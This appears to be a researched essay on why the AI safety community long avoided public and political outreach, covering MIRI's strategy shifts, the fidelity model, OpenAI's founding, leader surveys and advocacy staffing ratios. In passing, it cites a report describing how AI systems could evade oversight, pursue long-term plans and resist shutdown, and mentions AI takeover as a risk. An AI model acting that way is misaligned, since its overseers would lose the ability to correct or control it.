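# Why AI safety communities avoided the public and policymakers, and whether outreach works

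## What broad outreach is and what would count as success

Broad outreach on AI risk means telling the general public, or lawmakers as a body, that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe, and asking them to act on it. The alternative is to build relationships with a few insiders, such as a minister's adviser or a head of research at an AI company. For most of their history, the people most worried about AI focused on insiders. In the last few years, some of them have turned to advertisements, popular books, street protests and briefings for members of parliament, while others still think this is wasteful or dangerous. They disagree partly about what counts as success, because a campaign can reach people without convincing them, or convince them without changing any laws.

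### The community and its fear

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and activists who work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, and the rationalist movement, which developed around web forums such as LessWrong. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members meet on forums, make forecasts, write research papers and run prize competitions, and they work in the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish them from the AI ethics community, which presses for remedies to harms that AI already causes. The distinction matters for outreach because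 people who tell pollsters they worry about AI may fear for their jobs without supporting the AI safety community's cause.

That cause is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual source of the danger in these discussions is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes how humans could lose control if AI systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown.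 Experts differ widely on how likely that is, so outreach on AI risk asks people to act on a disputed forecast, whereas a seat belt campaign can cite accident statistics.

### Inside game, outside game, and four audiences

People in the field divide their tactics into an inside game, which seeks change from within companies and governments, and an outside game, which pressures them from outside. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives examples of both. The UK government's AI Security Institute worked from the inside by recruiting technical staff from leading AI companies to test their models, while the activist Michael Trazzi applied outside pressure with a week-long hunger strike in front of Google DeepMind's London offices. Confrontation like this can help or harm a movement's moderates, which protest scholars call the radical flank effect.

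Broad outreach only partly overlaps with the outside game. A briefing for a member of parliament (MP) goes through the ordinary channels of government, but it counts as broad outreach if the campaign means to brief every MP it can. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 post by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), treats such briefings as a borderline case, "insider-ish" but fairly visible. In the post's account, insiders mostly work within the Overton window, the range of positions people can state in politics without losing standing, while outsiders try to move it.

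*The Advocacy Strategy Framework* (Coffman and Beer, 2015) charts any campaign on a grid, with its audiences along one side (the public, people who influence policy, and decision makers) and the changes it seeks along the other (awareness, will and action). For AI, the decision makers fall into at least three groups that need different approaches, so there are at least four audiences including the general public.

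The general public passes no laws, but voters can influence what policymakers prioritize. According to the CeSIA post, child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it, not because experts ranked it first. An early draft of the post said that the public has no power, but the author withdrew that claim.

Legislators are numerous, and each has little power alone. A blunt message carries little risk, because a campaigner who puts one of them off has hundreds left to try. Senior officials are few and powerful. The CeSIA author estimates that two or three people in the French executive matter for AI policy, and that a well-briefed cabinet adviser is far more valuable than a random member of parliament. The author advises making oneself useful to such people for months before pressing the real message. But this access can end with an election, and the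 advice is tailored to France. In Britain, the prime minister comes from the legislature and backbenchers can force a government to change course.

Discussions of "the public" tend to leave out company staff as an audience. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of activism by AI researchers and engineers, much of it aimed at their own employers. Belfield attributed its successes to a coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power staff had because companies wanted more AI talent than they could find. On that account, staff would have less bargaining power if they became easier to replace.

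Campaigners tend to measure success differently depending on their audience. The CeSIA post counts how often official documents cite the organisation's recommendations. It also reports an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk. He argues that officials cite language that was already inside the Overton window, so a high count may show only that the campaigner has adapted to the officials. Another 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, would judge work on AI governance by "minds moved". That measure is closer to the purpose of outreach, though changing minds is still several steps from making the world safer.

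### From attention to lower risk

Those steps form a chain. People have to notice the message (attention) and come to believe the danger is real (belief). The danger then has to rank high among the things they think about unprompted or vote on (what political scientists call salience). Some of them must then act, for example by writing a letter, voting or signing a statement (action). Enough action may change what a government does (policy), and the policy may make a catastrophe less likely (lower risk).

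Campaigners describe similar chains but emphasize different steps. Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, lists attention, information, persuasion and action, and calls persuasion the easiest because people who learn of a threat to their lives naturally care about it. ControlAI (2026), in its impact report for 2025, extends the chain from awareness among lawmakers and the public to national laws against developing superintelligence, and then to international agreements modelled on those that restrain nuclear weapons.

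Knowing about a risk may not lead so easily to caring about it. Communication theorists use the term "information deficit model" for the belief that it does, which an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates with the idea that people would wear seat belts if only they knew the odds. AI may be an exception, since many people have not heard the argument. But a person can accept the argument and never think of it again, so belief and salience need separate links.

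The link from action to policy also depends on unstated assumptions. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) lists the assumptions behind a campaign for a new policy. The message reaches the right people, they care enough to spend time and money on it, political leaders listen to the public and are in some way accountable to it, and the policy would work. The last assumption is easy to forget, but if it is false, a campaign could get its law passed without reducing the danger.

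A large effect can shrink quickly. Suppose an advertisement reaches a million adults (an invented figure) in a country that is considering a bill on AI.

| Link | Assumption | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A million adults watch the advertisement | 1,000,000 people |
| Belief | 20% of them newly come to think the risk serious | 200,000 people |
| Salience | 5% of the new believers rank it among their chief concerns three months later | 10,000 people |
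| Action | 10% of that group write to their legislator | 1,000 letters |
| Policy | The letters raise the bill's chance of passing from 10% to 10.5% | Half a percentage point |
| Lower risk | The law would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.8% | 0.001 percentage points |

The last figure is 0.5% of 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. A campaign would lead its report with one of two accurate numbers, the million viewers or the 200,000 converts.

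Because the links multiply, doubling the share of believers who still care after three months does as much good as doubling the audience, and may cost less. In real politics, results are less proportional to effort than the table implies. A thousand letters spread over 500 legislators come to two each, which an office might ignore, but the same thousand sent to the ten members of one committee might decide a vote. One in 100,000 is also not obviously a poor return. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing it is worth 80,000 lives in expectation. But this number, like the discouraging one, depends on the entries for policy and lower risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

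The entry for policy could also be negative. Outreach backfires when it makes the risk, or the politics of the risk, worse. This can happen through polarisation, in which a position on an issue becomes a mark of party loyalty. If the advertisement led one party to adopt the bill as a cause and the other to vow to block it, the bill's chance of passing might fall by half a percentage point. The same arithmetic would then give a small increase in risk, even though all the figures higher up the table would look just as good.

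### The problem of the counterfactual

A campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the outreach. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. If public support for an AI law rose from 50% to 60% during a year of campaigning but would have reached 59% anyway, the campaign caused only one percentage point of the increase.

For AI the missing comparison is unusually hard to reconstruct, because many things that could move opinion are growing at once. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes several from the spring of 2026. In March protesters gathered outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. On 10 April somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Meanwhile, a network of political action committees was raising tens of millions of dollars for candidates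 friendly to the industry, and a populist backlash was building against data centres and billionaires. A pollster who found more concern in May than in February could not have said which of these caused the increase, or whether it came from people using the newest models.

The models themselves may be the strongest rival explanation. According to the CeSIA post, insiders argue that the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model did far more to alert people to the risks than any open letter. The post partly agrees, but says that policymakers afterwards took cyberattacks more seriously and not loss of control. Each startling release also brings the campaigns donors and volunteers, so public concern and campaign activity would rise together even if the campaigns had no effect.

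Sometimes the credit cannot be divided even in principle. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends drafting policies before a warning shot, meaning a visible AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might move people to act. Suppose a law then passes that needed both the incident and the draft. Either could be given full credit, because the law would not have passed without it. Inside and outside games often depend on each other in this way. A colleague of the CeSIA author suggested that what the post called insider victories had depended on outside pressure. The author partly accepted this but replied that somebody still had to use the opportunities.

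The effects of advocacy are hard to judge even in older causes. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compare the American campaigns for health care reform and a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent years on media work, coalitions and winning help from business. In 2010 the health care bill became law, while the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". They also point out that opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it, so a tactic that succeeded once may fail the next time.

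The conversion rate, the share of people briefed who then take the public step asked of them, is a simple example of the problem. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a 2026 assessment, excludes politicians who signed the group's statement without a meeting, so its rate counts only signers who were briefed. But politicians who agree to a meeting may already have been sympathetic, and there is no comparison group to show how many would have signed after a plain email.

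### Which studies can test which link

Attention is the easiest to measure, since platforms count views and campaigns count meetings. But view counts don't measure how many viewers are new to the community. When CeSIA examined its LinkedIn page, it found that the vast majority of likes came from people already in the community.

The best way to test whether outreach changes beliefs is a randomised experiment. Researchers show a message to a randomly chosen group and use the people who didn't see it to estimate what the first group would have believed otherwise. But they usually measure answers given minutes later by people paid to pay attention. Measuring salience requires polls that ask the same open question every year, such as what the country's most important problem is. These polls can show a trend but seldom its cause.

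A campaign can count actions, and it could invite people at random to see how many extra letters the invitation produces. Judging what an action is worth is a separate problem. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group asks lawmakers for a public stance because this is a tangible signal that anyone can verify. One reader of Alfour's post objected that signing a vague statement is a "fake" action and that passing a law which costs companies money is a real one. Alfour answered that the aim was a sequence of public steps, each harder and more important than the last, which is a fair test if the later steps happen.

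The policy link is hard to test by experiment. Naeve and colleagues reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy, all of which concerned the behaviour of individuals or groups, and found none of policy advocacy. For a whole campaign they suggest process tracing, in which an investigator reconstructs how a decision came about and asks how surprising each clue would be if the campaign had made no difference. By this test, a clause copied word for word from a campaigner's draft is strong evidence, while a friendly remark from a minister is weak. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, recommend a related method that examines whether advocacy contributed to a change, but concede that their field has lacked good, rigorous examples. Most evaluators of advocacy prefer to speak of contribution, according to BetterEvaluation's *Is there a "right" approach to establishing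 causation in advocacy evaluation?*, but some insist on a valid counterfactual. There is hardly ever one for a single national law, so careful case histories are the best available evidence, though they leave more room for wishful reading than an experiment does.

Researchers can't directly observe the final link, between changes in AI companies' behavior and a prevented catastrophe, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves no evidence of what prevented it. They can only study whether a law changed what the companies do, then argue from engineering and forecasts about how much that change improved safety.

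## How the field came to avoid publicity, and how that changed

The AI safety community moved away from publicity through several decisions, each made for different reasons, some of which had little to do with the public. Its oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spent much of its first thirteen years seeking attention. It cut back in 2013, and later decisions by MIRI and others pushed the field further towards private work. Critics who say the community kept quiet for too long often assume instead that it considered going public once and decided against it.

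### The Singularity Institute looks for an audience

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to believe that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on making such an AI safe.

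Yudkowsky had doubts about mass politics early on. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compared "majoritarian" strategies, which work only if most of society goes along, with local strategies that one well-funded group can carry out. A majoritarian strategy required many years of building a movement, luck, and a public already willing to listen. He warned that history books focus on the movements that had an impact and neglect the vast majority, which came to nothing. He advised people against trying unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to the effort. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but much easier than changing the politics of the world.

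The institute still wanted people to hear about the problem. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at about 1,000, and listed coverage in TIME, The New York Times and other major outlets. Yudkowsky also wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear reasoning that became the founding texts of LessWrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the field's main donors, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and that pointing it out was by far its most important contribution. Some sympathisers worried about the institute's image. They said academics often confused it with Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for two months' tuition and which some of them regarded as a scam.

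In April 2013, soon after changing its name, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put "less effort into public outreach". It had already sold the Summit to Singularity University. More outreach might not add much, it said, and two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new one at Cambridge, were starting to speak publicly with a prestige that MIRI couldn't match. MIRI expected publicity to continue through these better-placed groups while it concentrated on mathematics, partly because a mathematician could take an interest in a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's fears. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant from MIRI added that it needed to start making technical progress "since no one else will".

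MIRI's *2013 in Review* assessed the little outreach that remained. Staff had spoken about controlling superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere, to about 195 people by the reviewer's recollection. Only the talks at an effective altruism conference had brought traceable results, including some donations. MIRI had also invited major journalists to two events and got no major stories. The reviewer blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believe and the speaker's conclusion.

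"Indirect" outreach, which taught people to reason better before raising the subject of AI, seemed to work well. MIRI had handed out more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. When the reviewer asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI's circle, they most often named this story.

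That was a sensible reading of the evidence for an organisation looking for donors and mathematicians, but the evidence had almost no bearing on politics. A campaign for a law needs many people who are worried enough to support it, but they don't have to follow every step of the argument. MIRI had not tested whether ordinary voters or politicians could become that worried, and it couldn't have found out from a talk to 20 people at Facebook.

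### A best-seller and a new AI company

The next burst of publicity came from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI planned to help promote it but classed this as outreach to researchers rather than publicity, because the book was a scholarly monograph. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a "dense meditation" but reported that it had become a New York Times best-seller. Bostrom was not very happy with the conversation that followed. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), he wrote that people were too quick to form opinions about thinking machines and tended to turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché.

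The book's readers included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, Altman praised the book and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and OpenAI was publicly announced that December. The exchange is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails released through the lawsuit between the two men and by OpenAI itself.

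Many people in the field concluded that warning people about advanced AI leads some of them to build it. The idea was still current in 2022, when a LessWrong user imagined persuading the games programmer John Carmack to work on AI safety, "only to get him interested enough that he starts up an AGI company". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Carmack had already started working on AGI by then, though nobody showed that a warning had prompted him.

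The emails support part of the lesson. Altman took the danger seriously and responded by building AI, but he did so because he also believed that nobody could stop AI and that Google would otherwise build it first. Musk's emails suggest that rivalry alone might have been a sufficient motive. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Altman had also drafted or planned a letter on regulation. He proposed holding it back until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

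The story is also a poor argument against telling the public. According to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, the same compilation on LessWrong, Musk and Altman had both met Bostrom by the end of 2015. They were wealthy technologists with access to the leading thinker on the subject, the kind of people an insider strategy targets. If their response was a disaster, it counts at least as much against cultivating a few powerful people as against addressing millions of ordinary ones, who couldn't have started a rival to DeepMind.

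Private criticism also did little to change OpenAI's course. The founders had promised to spread AI technology widely, and within a week of the launch the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this plan in *Should AI Be Open?*, which the Future of Life Institute republished. Altman had worried about a "Dr. Evil" getting hold of a superintelligence. Alexander replied that if anyone could control the first one, humanity would be luckier than it could reasonably expect. An acquaintance sent Musk the essay in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, answered that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment.

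### Fidelity and closed research

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which coordinates much of the effective altruism movement, once made the mass media a key part of its work, but it had its own bad experience with the press. Kerry Vaughan's *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* (2017) explained why it stopped. Fidelity means how much of an idea is preserved when it is passed on. Vaughan worried that a newspaper would strip away an idea's depth and qualifications, even if it reported the simplified version accurately.

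His example was "earning to give", the proposal that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Philosophers had worked through the objections in a 15-page journal article and a 100-page thesis, but the press reduced the idea to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", and Vaughan feared lasting damage. In a model by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, a campaign that makes people aware of an idea without making them like it can win converts now but reduce the total number who will ever accept it. CEA therefore moved towards books, podcasts, conferences and academic work.

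The post was about effective altruism in general, and Vaughan gave no figure for how many readers the headlines had put off. He granted that reaching a much larger audience sometimes justified simplifying, and later pointed out that some misunderstandings do far less harm than others. Still, the model gave an existing caution a respectable name, and AI safety drew many of its people and much of its money from effective altruism, which had adopted the model. *Why We're Getting the Fidelity Model Wrong*, a later critique, described it as "widely referenced within EA spaces".

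MIRI became more secretive the following year, for other reasons. In November 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay inside the institute unless staff saw a specific benefit in releasing them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, argued in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that insights into making AI safe might also help others make it more powerful, and that nobody could easily predict which ones would. Researchers who worried about this avoided some of their own ideas, and they reported thinking more freely when they could work in private. Early ideas were also of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. Soares expected the secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and he considered these drawbacks substantial.

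This policy covered research findings, and MIRI could still warn people about AGI. In the same document, Soares wrote openly that AGI was a likely cause of existential catastrophe. But he ruled out spending MIRI's time on persuasion. He wrote that well-targeted outreach could be highly valuable, but that it already made up most of the work people were doing out of concern about AGI. He also thought that ideas spread among scientists only after somebody has made them coherent, and that before then "evangelism would do you little good among serious thinkers".

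MIRI stepped back from outreach in both 2013 and 2018 because it thought others were handling it. By 2018, the outreach Soares had in mind was mostly aimed at machine-learning researchers. A sensible division of labour could therefore leave almost nobody addressing the general public, even if no organisation had chosen that outcome.

### The arguments of 2022

The case for leaving the problem to researchers soon weakened. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and a year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". In 2022 newcomers to the forums were asking why nobody seemed to be telling the public about the problem.

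One of them wrote on LessWrong that bad press would be better than the present silence, and sometimes wondered whether the people there were "all larping", or play-acting their fear. The replies were representative of opinion before ChatGPT. One reader answered that it is usually much easier to make things worse than better, so any campaign needed careful analysis first. Another said the Obama administration had cut mercury emissions with hardly anyone noticing, but had achieved little on carbon dioxide, which people argued about a lot. Someone else thought this had cause and effect backwards, because carbon dioxide drew attention only after it became clear that limiting it would cost many businesses money. Another reader looked forward to AI becoming a political issue because "Politicized issues get money."

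A member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a small group that worked on public communication, thought both sides overestimated what publicity could do. Musk, Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had all spoken out, and there were already at least a dozen books. Yet a typical newspaper ran perhaps a few articles a year on the subject, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate change. If all this had moved opinion so little, a beginner's first article was unlikely to do irreversible harm.

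On the Effective Altruism Forum, another writer described the movement's consensus as roughly that being blunt with the broader public about AI risk "would cause social havoc". The writer imagined stock markets collapsing, modern Luddites forming movements, and people breaking the law because nothing mattered any more. The writer was reporting a personal impression from conversations, not a survey or decision, although people sometimes treat such statements as proof of a policy of silence. One reader immediately called the idea "odd and patronising to the general public" and asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to climate change. Someone replied that climate change was exactly the worry, because about half of American politicians now felt obliged to oppose action on it. Another reader thought a little havoc might be welcome if it led to regulations that choked off AI progress.

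By the end of the year, people inside the field were making related arguments. In November, Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen proposed that more people should work on "buying time" instead of technical research, though they focused more on AI researchers and companies than on the public. In December, Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She found it strange that people who expected AI to kill everyone so rarely considered trying to prevent or delay building it. Colleagues had told her that trying to do so was impossible or would be uncooperative towards AI researchers. Grace replied that societies had held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear power, without a world government. She also doubted that ordinary people would be so hard to convince.

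Grace's essay gave the field a reason to seek publicity. A large audience is mostly a distraction if the plan is to solve a mathematical problem, but slowing down an industry requires laws, and passing them requires support from politicians and voters.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay appeared. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was one of the few people who were prepared. He later said he had seen the change coming in 2022, partly from anxious conversations among well-connected guests at a rich person's party. He cut back his technical work, ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, and wrote a paper for lay readers on how natural selection might favour AIs over humans. He held the finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4.

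New open letters about the danger of AI appeared in spring 2023, and Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing. Some effective altruists were appalled. One forum commenter read the essay as asking governments to commit to military strikes, even on nuclear powers. The same year, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which organises street protests, and Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI.

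That summer a long-time LessWrong reader asked, in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), why nobody had spent the previous decade preparing slogans, media training and political contacts. The replies are the most direct evidence on whether the field had rejected publicity or merely neglected it, although they were written in hindsight.

The organiser of a volunteer-run website on AI safety, who had been doing public education at the time, said that the field's thinkers had "very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and had sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach. By this account, the field rejected outreach deliberately. Another commenter couldn't recall any widely known discussion of the need to prepare, which suggests neglect. Others said that the community had been tiny, that its members were mostly computer scientists with no gift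 for publicity, and that for fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care. They also said that a plan written in 2015 would have gone out of date every couple of years.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had expected the subject to become mainstream and the quality of discussion to fall. He saw no good way to improve the public debate himself, so he chose to advise people who made important decisions, which was part of why he joined a company. The change came more suddenly than he expected, and if he had foreseen that, he would have wanted the community to have more "huge asks" ready.

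These accounts are compatible. The field had tried publicity through conferences, essays and a best-seller, and some of its members did discourage more. But it had hardly tried a political campaign with a demand that the public could support, and before 2022 it seldom had such a demand to make.

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. At a US Senate forum the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe. Bourgon still thought political efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but he rated every other plan lower. MIRI's goal was an international agreement to halt progress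 towards smarter-than-human AI.

Bourgon also wrote that MIRI had in the past mostly done research and outreach to technical audiences. That is accurate for the decade after 2013, but MIRI once wrote that before then it did "some research and much public outreach". The idea that the field had never tried public outreach comes partly from forgetting those earlier years.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the shift toward communication. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, wrote in a footnote to the announcement that research remained MIRI's greater strength. She expected more from giving AI companies and scientific advisers solid technical evidence than from presenting philosophical arguments to the public. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the announcement wondered whether people hired for technical ability could learn such different work. MIRI was also starting from a low level of communication.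 *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), which told subscribers about the new emphasis, was its first newsletter since July 2022.

A month later the communications manager laid out the approach in MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (2024). MIRI would bluntly tell policymakers, their advisers and the general public that frontier AI development had to stop worldwide. Several people had advised more diplomacy, but plenty of organisations were already being diplomatic, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened their views in public. MIRI left protests to others and asked people who had "largely kept silent" about AI risk to start by talking to friends and family.

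### Where the organisations stand in late 2026

The field has no shared position on publicity today. MIRI, which published a book for general readers in 2025, publicly calls for a worldwide halt. PauseAI still protests, and ControlAI still briefs legislators. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that developed alongside CEA, now makes online videos, a medium it might have avoided under the fidelity model. CeSIA in France still puts much of its effort into outreach to officials.

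Many other organisations do research but do not campaign. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a cluster of non-profits, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, whose staff often know one another socially and publish on their own forums. Many depend on the same few donors. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, so its views on outreach are unusually influential.

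Safety researchers at AI companies face limits on what they can say publicly that hardly existed when MIRI gave up the Summit. DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish or post online from about 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff comb through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoid some projects because they doubt they could get the results approved.

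## How widely the reluctance was shared: surveys, staffing and testimony

The AI safety community now shows little sign of the consensus its critics often describe, that ordinary people and politicians were not worth persuading. In February 2026, leaders of the field ranked advocacy and policy among the areas most in need of more resources, and placed technical safety research tenth of fourteen. But the field still employs far more researchers than advocates, and some organisations leave the dangers that worry them most out of their public documents. For the years before ChatGPT, nearly all the evidence is testimony, much of it from people reporting what they thought everyone else believed.

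### What the leaders said

The February survey went to people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by CEA for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organisers listed 14 sub-fields and let each person choose up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Only about nine of the 58 people who answered this question (15%) chose technical AI safety research.

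That is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that politicians are a waste of time. But the question was about where to put additional resources, so a respondent could think research deserved most of the money and still choose advocacy because it had so little. The organisers also didn't ask whether voters or legislators could be persuaded, and someone who chose advocacy may have been thinking of private meetings with officials.

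Some respondents may also have wanted advocacy about a different danger. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), respondents on average slightly favoured spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over (−0.14), the risk ControlAI and PauseAI campaign about. They favoured spending more on the risk of people using AI to seize power (+0.78). One respondent called this second risk "potentially more legible to politicians and the public". Those who expected AGI by 2032, however, leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI.

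Readers of the results soon pointed out that the guest list was selective. One estimated that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking in the field, and complained that the organisers had promoted memos about human takeover before polling attendees. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another reader listed five schools of thought, including MIRI's and PauseAI's, and an attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. If the missing people were mostly campaigners, the survey understates support for advocacy. It also can't show what the same leaders thought in 2016 or 2022.

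People in the field misjudge one another's views. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* describes a survey of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Respondents thought their work was unlikely to speed up the development of more powerful AI, but wrongly expected their colleagues to think this more likely. They also overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence. These findings show how a view held by few people could pass for a consensus, though they aren't about outreach. The forum writer who reported in 2022 that the movement feared "social havoc" was relying on the same kind of impression. A survey could test that impression by asking people for their own view of outreach and their guess at everyone else's.

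### Three researchers for every advocate

Staffing is better evidence of what the field has chosen to do. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe counted the people working on AI governance in the United States and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was then running out of money.

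He worked from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He classified managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors, and people who recruit for the field or organise its conferences.

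Green-Lowe had a stake in the result, since he wanted donors to move money into advocacy and most of them had turned his group down. But the ratio stays at about three to one or higher under some changes to his method. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to about four to one. He also left out his own ten staff, and counting them all as advocates would lower it to about 3.1 to one. Researchers do some advocacy too, but when he assumed that they all spent a tenth of their time on it, half as effectively as professionals, the ratio was still nearly three to one. He didn't publish his list of names, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

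The ratio shows where staff went, but not why, or what the right balance would be. It also reveals little about attitudes to the general public, because someone who only meets senators' aides counts as an advocate. Green-Lowe argued that fewer people should work in supporting roles than do the central work, since a building site with one carpenter has little use for five surveyors. The head of CeSIA, who cites the count in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, would prefer one or even three advocates per researcher. The same ratio for an established cause, such as climate change, would make it easier to judge how unusual AI safety is.

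Donors have helped to produce this balance. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, which also puts the ratio at three to one, calls their preference for research understandable, because failed research usually only wastes effort, while advocacy can make AI policy partisan or lock in bad rules. In late 2024 an official who led AI governance work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest donor, said that most of its funding in the area had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, not to advocating specific interventions. The official explained that staff were very unsure how large the risks were, which were the most worrying and what would reduce them.

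One critic with an interest in policy alleged on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy had gone further and tried to "block or restrain" several attempts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. The critic believed the funder considered the messengers too inexperienced and the possible harm too great. The critic named no cases, thought the practice had eased, and acknowledged that some of the gatekeeping might have prevented harm. Open Philanthropy's official didn't directly address this allegation, but said that outsiders usually guess wrong about why it refuses a grant, and that it often turns down good projects because another funder would suit them better.

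### What organisations leave out

If the field's organisations were holding back, their written advice to governments might show it. CeSIA ran a keyword search of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance, and found "takeover" in only one. One reader thought this misleading and had an AI model look for the idea instead. It found 108 submissions that raised loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar. The head of CeSIA agreed that "takeover" was too narrow a test, but replied that losing control of an AI is not the same as extinction. Another check, of 64 submissions about AI pursuing its own goals, found about nine that described the danger in existential terms.

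| Content of the submission | Method | Number | Share of 1,534 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | Word search | 518 | 34% |
| Loss of control or catastrophic misalignment | AI model reading every submission | 108 | 7% |
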